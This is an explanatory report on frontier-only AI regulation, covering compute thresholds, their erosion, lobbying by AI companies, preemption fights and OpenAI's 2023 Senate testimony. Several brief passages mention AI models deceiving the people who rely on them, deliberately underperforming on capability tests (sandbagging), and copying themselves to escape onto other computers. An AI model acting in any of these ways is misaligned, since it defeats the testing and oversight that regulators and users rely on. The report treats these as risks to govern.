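# Frontier-Only and International AI Regulation as the Technology Industry's Alternative to Broad AI Law

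## What frontier-only regulation is, and two readings of it

Frontier-only regulation is law that binds the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models and leaves all other AI to existing law. Since 2023 the leaders of several AI companies have warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and have asked governments for such rules, for an international agency modelled on the one that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, or for both. Part of this is now law in the United States. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, covers statutes in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. People disagree sharply about whether the narrow scope matches where the danger lies or keeps broader regulation away.

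A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify changes as new ones are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26. Broad AI law instead regulates uses of AI, such as hiring, lending or policing, whatever the size of the model. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 act are the usual examples.

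Licensing means that an activity may not begin without a regulator's permission. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter, which is important in the United States because states have passed most of the AI statutes so far.

### Model, developer or use

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the three main things a legislator can choose to trigger a rule: the model, the company that develops it, and the use. Existing rules illustrate each option. Drug regulation applies to the product, so a new medicine needs approval whoever makes it. Bank supervision applies to the institution, and the Federal Reserve scrutinizes American banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely, whatever products they sell. Rules about self-driving cars apply to a use. Arkansas requires such a car to be able to cross a railway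 safely before it may operate, regardless of the size of the model steering it.

Regulation by model puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use their models. But danger does not always come from a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with it. Neither is alarming alone, but a rule applied to one model at a time would miss the danger of combining them. It would also miss the theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

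Regulation by use leaves developers free to experiment and catches harm where it lands. But some hazards arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive the people who rely on it, those people are badly placed to notice, and a duty on them does little good. Use-based rules can also spread very wide. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main exhibit is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators dropped in 2025, which would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and similar things. Suppose a small business advertises a vacancy on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert, so on a literal reading the business might owe the state an impact assessment for posting it. (By Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account the bill exempted small businesses that merely use AI, so the example works better with a mid-sized employer.)

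They prefer to regulate the developer, for instance any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Companies change more slowly than models, and a regulator could then examine security, staff vetting and internal use as well as the product. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of ordinary measures of company size such as headcount, which would miss a small laboratory like DeepSeek and include a large retailer that is only trying AI out. A threshold based on AI research spending would exclude the retailer but could still miss a laboratory that spends little.

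Actual proposals combine these triggers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposes a rule that is still frontier-only but tests both the model and the developer. It would cover a company only if the company trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research.

The choice of trigger also leaves open how heavy the duties are. Licensing is at the heavy end. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) suggests that regulators might in time approve large training runs in advance, as they already approve rocket launches and some biological experiments. A duty to undergo testing is much lighter. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a federal centre would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not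 block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Both schemes are "frontier regulation", so a company reported to support frontier regulation could mean either one.

### What a small hiring tool shows

A firm might sell software for ranking job applicants, built on a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The model costs little to train, and nobody could build a weapon with it. A frontier-only law would not apply to the firm, the model or the employers who buy the software.

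Such tools can still do harm. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of six open-weight models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Phi 3. The models played recruiters and job-seekers while the researchers varied the wording of the job posting. Postings with assertive, go-getting language lowered the scores the models gave female candidates. Wording that hinted at exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates far more, with effects of about 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The researchers traced most of this to an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Real applications often carry only a name, so the effect in actual hiring may well be smaller.

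This kind of harm also does not grow with the power of the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a test of fourteen models on matched applications, with more than 24,000 paired postings for each model. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. A compute threshold is therefore no guide to this kind of harm, whether or not it is a good guide to catastrophic risk.

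Companies exempt from frontier rules must still follow other laws. An employer who rejects applicants by race breaks discrimination law with or without software, a seller who lies about a product is subject to consumer protection law, and product liability applies too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators can often deal with AI harms under powers they already have. But violations are hard to prove, because a rejected applicant, for example, seldom knows that software ranked the applications, let alone how. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published a letter against an earlier plan to freeze state AI law, arguing that without rules that force some transparency, state officials may be unable to enforce even general tort and discrimination law against an AI system.

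Broad AI law is meant to supply that transparency, but it does not always do so. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many decided that it did not, a result researchers called null compliance. The hiring tool therefore shows a gap in frontier-only regulation, but a broad statute does not necessarily fill it.

### Rules where the danger is

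On one reading, which this report calls the concentration reading, the scope is narrow because the risk is concentrated. Anthropic's short list of covered dangers consists of biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these. The company chose them because it considers them severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The case for a narrow scope rests largely on irreversibility. A court can order compensation for a biased hiring tool, though late and imperfectly, but it has no remedy for an engineered epidemic. It therefore makes some sense to focus on preventing the epidemic and leave the hiring tool to ordinary law.

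The case for frontier-only regulation also depends on the danger being concentrated in a few places. Belfield argues that it is, because frontier training needs enormous, visible and expensive computing sites, so regulators could focus on five to ten companies, each doing a frontier run only once or twice a year. For companies of that size, compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does, while everyone below the threshold would carry no burden. Anthropic gives the same reason for limiting transparency duties to established frontier developers, and OpenAI likewise wants to spare startups and researchers. Another argument is that governments employ few people who can examine an advanced model, and a law covering every employer with a chatbot would spread them thin.

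The best evidence for this reading concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recounts that in 2026 one frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. No hiring tool does anything comparable. This is good evidence that the top models at a given moment differ in kind from the rest, but the whole reading depends on how long only a few developers have that ability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for such rules, already cautioned that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, more of the effort should go into regulating their use. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. The concentration reading may therefore be right today and wrong in a few years, even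 if everyone has argued in good faith.

### A narrow rule in place of a wide one

On the displacement reading, a rule that is narrow or far in the future takes the place of rules that would bind sooner and more widely, and this is a large part of its appeal to the industry.

Preemption is the most direct way for this to happen. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would put duties on large frontier developers and freeze some state AI law for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), states could still regulate the use of AI, but not how companies build it. More than 130 organisations, including unions and consumer groups, signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They liked some of the frontier provisions, but described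 the ban on state law as the heart of the bill and the rest as "wrapping."

They argue that a state rule about how AI behaves is, in practice, a rule about how companies develop it, because a developer has to train a model differently to change its behavior. This applies both to stopping a model from coaching someone through making a bioweapon and to stopping a lending model from turning people down by race. A company can therefore argue that federal law overrides the state rule. Even if that argument would fail in court, a state attorney general with a small budget, facing years of litigation against some of the richest firms in the world, may decide not to bring the case.

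Lawyers who read the same draft for business clients were less alarmed. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advises companies that state law on employment, privacy, consumer protection and product liability would still apply to them. The two accounts are compatible, because the draft could leave a state law in force that the cost of litigation then makes hard to use. How often that would happen is a guess until a court has ruled on a few cases.

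Displacement can also happen politically, without a preemption clause. Legislatures have limited time for any subject, and passing a weak statute can use up the political will to pass a strong one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes this complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Hashim wants tougher frontier rules and has no particular interest in hiring software. Delay has a similar effect. Belfield expects that an international AI agency and its companion institutions may take years or decades to build, so a chief executive can endorse such an agency now and have no obligations to it until it exists. Belfield's own plan, though, begins with domestic duties that a government could impose right away.

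The weak point of the displacement reading is that its proponents must show that the wider rule would otherwise have passed, or that officials would have enforced it. New York's null compliance gives reason to doubt the enforcement. The companies' recent proposals are also narrower than this reading suggests. OpenAI asks Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks and to leave other areas, such as youth protection, to the states. Anthropic would allow preemption only alongside a rigorous federal regime, and then only for specific frontier functions.

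### Telling the readings apart

Both readings can be true of the same proposal. An executive may sincerely fear an AI-made pathogen and also prefer a rule that exempts most of the company's products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes regulatory capture as a tendency of regulation to reflect concentrated industry preferences over the public interest. That can happen without anyone lying, and a self-interested proposal can still be sound. The usual suspicion that big firms want rules that drive out small rivals fits frontier-only regulation rather badly, since the small rivals are exempt.

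It helps to judge a rule's merits separately from what is lost when it displaces other rules. Bullock (2026) does this in *Congress Should Do Something*, calling the Great American AI Act the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but net-negative as written because of its preemption. Motives are mostly hidden, but readers can examine conduct and legal text, and they can ask four questions of any proposal.

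1. Does the scope follow evidence of danger? Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold to suit the purpose of the rule. If the worry is misuse, test models for the dangerous ability. If it is harm from mass adoption, count users and look at what they use the model for, hiring included. A scope that suits the proposer better than it suits the stated danger is a bad sign.

2. Does the proposer accept costly duties when a real bill arrives? Support in principle is free, and voluntary promises are not worth much more. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three of the top companies have, in the space of two years, retreated from safety promises they had made or found ways around them. A company's position on audits, fines and the power to stop a release tells far more.

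3. Does the proposal leave other law standing? Here the wording can be checked. ARI and Anthropic use nearly identical language: preemption should reach only the functions that Congress has expressly chosen to occupy, and compliance with the federal rules should give no immunity from state claims. A clause that goes further needs a reason.

4. Does the proposer put as much effort into near, enforceable rules as into distant ones? There is nothing suspicious about wanting an international agency. It becomes suspicious when the same company praises the agency in speeches and sends lobbyists against the state bill that would take effect next January.

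## How a training-compute threshold works and how well it tracks danger

If only a few models are dangerous, a law needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone can use them. Most frontier rules do this by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. Training a frontier model takes so many of them that people write the totals as powers of ten, where each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation.

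### The arithmetic

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and developers train it on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice that much work again to correct the parameters. This makes six operations per parameter per token, which gives a rule of thumb:

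training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by each other and by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This model would be covered by a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not by one with a threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the lower threshold.

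One can also calculate the same number from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 would therefore take about 5,300 such chips running for ten weeks, a scale no developer would reach by accident. In practice it would take more chips or more time, since chips rarely run at full speed.

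### Why regulators count computation

The first American rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production for national defence, to make certain developers report to the government. They had to describe their training plans, how they would protect the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. These tests covered biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, among other things.

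The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models these duties covered. Until the Secretary did so, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which could in theory complete a 10^26 run in under twelve days. These provisions gave the government information but no power to stop a training run or a release. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, so in practice it applied to the next generation of models. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, which a few models had already passed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

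The most practical reason to base a threshold on computation, rather than on something closer to harm, is probably timing. Developers plan expensive runs in detail, so they know the approximate figure before training starts, early enough to tighten security before there is a model to steal. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until it exists. A high threshold also exempts universities and most startups without a separate clause, because runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that at 2024 rental prices a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run. Cloud providers can check how much computation a customer used without seeing its code or data. And a company cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less computation, because with the same methods that produces a worse model.

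Training compute is connected to danger through scaling laws, the regularities by which a model's prediction error falls steadily as compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more ways of doing harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is loose, so they give the threshold a limited role. They argue that crossing it should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this to American environmental practice, where a contaminant above a set concentration prompts a full assessment.

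Heim and Koessler's defence of the training-compute threshold only partly supports the case for frontier-only law, because it assumes that something like broad AI law exists alongside the threshold. They argue that most requirements in a complete system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. They would address bias in hiring, education and public services through rules on those uses, and privacy and copyright through rules on every general-purpose model.

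### The same ability for less computation

A fixed threshold becomes outdated because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed halves every eight months. After two years it has halved three times, so an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP now takes an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10^25. A training run that produces it is then far below a 10^26 threshold and only just above a 10^25 one.

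*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, based on models from 2012 to 2023. The range was roughly five to fourteen months. At fourteen months, the two-year figure is about 3 × 10^25. At five months, it is below 4 × 10^24, and the model falls below both thresholds.

Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the eight-month halving, this means that matching the ability produced by a $70 million final training run would cost about $4.5 million two years later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for compute-based rules, concedes that progress in hardware and software will erode many of them.

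A law could let a regulator update the threshold, but after a few years no single number could both keep the law narrow and cover the abilities that worried its drafters. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities. To keep covering only the few largest developers, it would have to raise the threshold, because the biggest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. If current trends continued for three years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 for the first goal or rise to about 6 × 10^27 for the second, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Both figures are extrapolations, but slower trends would only delay the problem.

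If the threshold stays fixed, more and more models will cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) offers a forecast that fits the recent past well, giving 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when the actual count was 24. Its growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026, and its median for the end of 2028 is 165. For the 10^26 threshold, its medians are 24 models at the end of 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 12 to 38, and 81 at the end of 2028. There may be fewer companies than models, since one developer may release several. Still, Belfield's description of five to ten companies, each with one or two big training runs a year, will not fit everyone above 10^25 for long.

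### Computation that the count leaves out

Falling compute requirements at least affect every developer gradually. The threshold has other problems because much of what makes a model capable happens outside the large training run that the formula measures.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of training text for the 8-billion-parameter one. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this requires about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the small model's own training. Counting it would roughly double the small model's total but leave it far below 10^25. Counting the large model's training too would make the small model exceed the threshold, but so would a great many other modest models trained on synthetic text.

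Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A billion tokens of fine-tuning would add less than a ten-thousandth to the compute of either model, yet that can be enough to teach a specialised skill or undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that two models with the same FLOP count rank as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. The person fine-tuning an open-weight model may have no connection to its original developer, which makes it hard for anyone to track the total compute used.

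The later stages of training have also come to use a larger share of compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, the long initial run on general text, because later stages usually added about 1 per cent. That advice is now dated, because by July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the later stages. The increase came largely from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on ever-larger pre-training runs would work less well as other approaches replaced them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

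A training-compute threshold does not count the computation a model uses to answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when given longer to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and code, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

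Heim and Koessler anticipated some of this. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^25 operations might perform like one trained with 10^26. They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer, and doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. The small reasoning models cast some doubt on that view, at least for code, which matters because much of the worry concerns hacking.

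Even the computation inside the big run is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether an experimental technique that achieved nothing should count at all. They also ask about a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with too little computation to reach the threshold. It is unclear whether the new model should be covered too. Hooker raises the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. Suppose a hypothetical model of this kind has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is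 above it. A law can settle each of these questions by definition, but two states may choose different definitions, and developers will have reason to design around whichever one applies.

The figures also come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States under the 2023 order set up an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or detect unreported training runs. Cloud billing records would help with rented chips but not with a company's own data centre, and checking across borders is harder still.

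### What Hooker and the defenders disagree about

Hooker wrote as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops language models. Hooker's central complaint is that no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise find no evidence in the technical literature that models above 10^26 are especially likely to be catastrophic.

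Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On one public leaderboard, the scores of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Hooker's own lab, released in 2024, easily beats BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, but the gap mostly reflects two years of progress. The comparison shows that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, which its defenders admit, but not that small models lead at any given moment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, replies that the best language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

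Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast a model's average error on text, but they are little help in predicting when a particular skill will arrive. Nobody can name the FLOP count at which a model becomes useful to someone making a pathogen. For example, by mid-2024 one protein model had exceeded the 2023 order's biological threshold sixfold without any evident jump in danger. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Hooker does report an exception, which is that skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. If that holds for hacking too, compute is a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk.

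The two camps' recommendations are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Heim and Koessler want compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Hooker would make it one part of a risk index and give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* gives policymakers similar advice and calls for clearer rules on counting FLOP. A percentile threshold adjusts automatically and gives the regulator a steady supply of cases to learn from. But a developer could not know before training whether a model would be in the top tenth, so a duty to protect it during training would come too late. The number of models covered would also depend on how many unimportant ones people released that year.

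### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues suggest comparing triggers by when their values become known, how easily they can be measured, and whether an outsider can check them. Compute does well on the first two. But it is too weak an indicator of risk, and they conclude that no law should use it alone.

A capability test tracks danger most closely, and the US government has now moved toward using one. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, which calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system is a covered frontier model. The order asks little of companies whose models are covered. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages them to give the government access 30 days before release, down from 90 in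 an earlier outline, and explicitly rules out licensing. The government may keep using a capability test even if these duties change.

Capability tests also have problems. A test can miss an ability that the model has, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. A company could choose favourable tests or make its model underperform, and a model might also underperform deliberately on its own. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to game, but developers then have more difficulty predicting whether the law will apply to them.

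Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests look for known dangers and can miss unknown ones. They want a worldwide system that can halt large training runs, so they keep compute as the main trigger and would use capability tests to adjust it. Regulators could lower the threshold whenever a model reached an established level of performance with less computation than before. This approach would work just as well in a milder law. Lowering the threshold would keep it tied to capability, but would also bring more developers under the law each year.

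Tests based on revenue or spending are cruder but easier to run, since a company knows its own accounts. Brundage and colleagues say such proxies are popular because they are simple to administer and predictable for the companies concerned. But a revenue test can miss a laboratory that earns nothing and gives its models away, and falling compute requirements will make it easier to stay under a spending test. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI as any general-purpose system within a year of the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition tracks ability more closely, but the number of systems it covers could change abruptly if progress slowed or sped up.

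Regulating the developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, removes several of the counting problems. OpenAI spends enough to qualify, so o1-mini would be covered whatever its FLOP count, and nobody would need to decide how to count restarted runs or synthetic text. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of such a law, for now, is to give the public and the government better evidence about the risks, and a regulator can gather that evidence more easily from a company than from one model at a time. Like Heim and Koessler, they limit their proposal to frontier risks. It excludes narrow systems, such as software for processing insurance claims, and they accept that other harmful uses of AI may need new law.

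### Hacking at the frontier and behind it

In 2026, more evidence emerged about cyberattacks than about any other catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws, presumably took well over 10^25 FLOP to train, so a compute threshold would cover it. A spending test or a test of hacking skill would also cover it. Early notice of such a model is valuable because software makers can repair the flaws it finds before attackers have a comparable tool.

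The attacks defenders faced by the autumn were more ordinary. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covers a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

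A frontier-only law does little to stop an attacker who downloads an open model, because the attacker is not a developer and has no duties under the law. Lowering the threshold after release does not recall the copies. The model may have been above the threshold already, since a model that takes little compute to run can take a lot to train. In that case, duties before release might have helped if the developer was in a country that imposed them. The law can do somewhat more about resold access, because a frontier developer can check who is using its accounts.

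The two kinds of evidence are consistent if a threshold marks where a new ability first appears but not where it will be found later. On the eight-month assumption, matching what Mythos Preview did in 2026 will take an eighth of the computation in 2028, and somebody may have published a model that can do it by then. This supports a weaker version of the concentration reading, in which frontier rules provide perhaps a year or two of warning. How useful that warning is depends on whether the people who run hospitals, banks and water systems use the time to fix their software, which a law that binds only AI developers cannot make them do.

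## OpenAI's 2023 proposals for licensing and an international agency

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for frontier-only regulation on 16 May 2023, two months after the company released GPT-4. He testified to a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

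### The Senate testimony

Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules each witness would make as king or queen for a day. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he asked for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

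Under this proposal, a government could refuse a license. Altman's (2023) prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, was vaguer, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Under registration alone, the government learns about a model but gains no power to stop it. A month later, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, told senators that OpenAI supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. He compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but left open how a law should define the models it covered.

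Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on that definition at the hearing. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to influence people's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create new biological agents.

The two examples would lead to quite different laws. A persuasion test might have covered GPT-4 immediately. Altman had already told Senator Josh Hawley that the models' ability to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Yet he told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what current models could do. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

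Altman wanted to spare smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers working at a small scale. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not ask for everyone else to be completely free of regulation, since a smaller model could still do great harm. The proposed licences were for future systems, so the products OpenAI was then selling would also have been exempt.

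The other witnesses' proposals would have applied sooner. Marcus wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before a company offered an AI system to about 100 million people, which made ChatGPT an obvious candidate. Montgomery wanted rules for high-risk uses, like those in the EU's draft AI Act, and saw no need for a new agency. Hirono doubted that rules on uses could work for a tool that people could use both to write jokes and to help with election fraud.

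Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules would look like action but change nothing and burden only small firms. Altman's exemptions addressed the burden on small firms. But his proposal would change nothing until the threshold applied to at least one company, and Altman gave neither a number for the threshold nor a date by which it would apply to anyone.

Altman did support some rules for current products. He agreed that people should know when they are dealing with an AI, and he favoured a national privacy law that would let them delete their data or keep it out of training. He was more guarded about commitments that would clearly burden OpenAI. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise that OpenAI would not train models on musicians' copyrighted work without consent, he said that creators should benefit and have control, but did not promise this.

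### "Governance of superintelligence"

At the hearing Altman also called for international standards and cited the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as a precedent. He admitted the idea sounded naive, but thought the United States had leverage because so few companies supply advanced chips.

Six days later he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, developed the idea in the company's short essay *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They made three suggestions for preparing.

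The first proposal was coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Such a limit would have constrained OpenAI directly and went well beyond anything in the Senate testimony. It would also have required an agreed way to measure capability each year, which the founders did not provide.

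Training compute is the obvious substitute. Limiting it would slow developers considerably, but by much less than the word "limit" suggests, because methods also improve. Suppose an agreement let the largest training runs double each year instead of growing fourfold. After three years they would be 8 times as large, rather than 64 times. But if the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, better methods alone would make each operation worth about 23 times as much. The effective compute of the largest runs would therefore grow about 180-fold, against about 1,450-fold without the agreement.

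The second suggestion was "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find such efforts. The founders proposed that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries then impose it. They wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country.

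Their third suggestion was research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open question. This would also make the agency's job harder, because inspectors cannot test a system against a safety standard that nobody yet knows how to write.

Under the heading "What's not in scope", the founders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without such regulation, "including burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying similar standards to weaker models would draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

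This plainly states the concentration reading, and it makes sense if the forecast is right. It is harder to square with Altman's testimony at the hearing. When Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, suggested independent testing labs and a kind of nutrition label for AI models, Altman called this a great idea and, referring to the accuracy of models like GPT-4, said that independent audits were very important. Less than a week later, OpenAI listed audits among the burdens from which such models should be free. The two statements are consistent if the first referred to voluntary audits and the second to compulsory ones, but a senator could easily have left the hearing expecting more than voluntary audits.

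### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

By then the EU was far along with a broad AI law, and its draft act sorted AI systems mainly by use. A system for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing among job applicants, would have to meet strict requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because the same model can summarise a novel or rank job applicants. In 2022 European lawmakers were considering several amendments to deal with them.

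Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom-of-information requests to find out what OpenAI had wanted from the E.U.'s AI Act. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the act would treat more systems as high-risk by default. The company followed up in September with a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo published in *TIME*.

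In that paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. One draft exempted developers of general-purpose models if their instructions ruled out such uses, but withdrew the exemption if they had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for potential misuse. It proposed instead to exempt developers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took reasonable measures against it.

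The objection is sound because a company that investigates misuse should not be worse off than one that avoids finding out. But OpenAI's proposed replacement would mostly have required what the company said it was already doing, and developers that complied would have been exempt from all the high-risk requirements.

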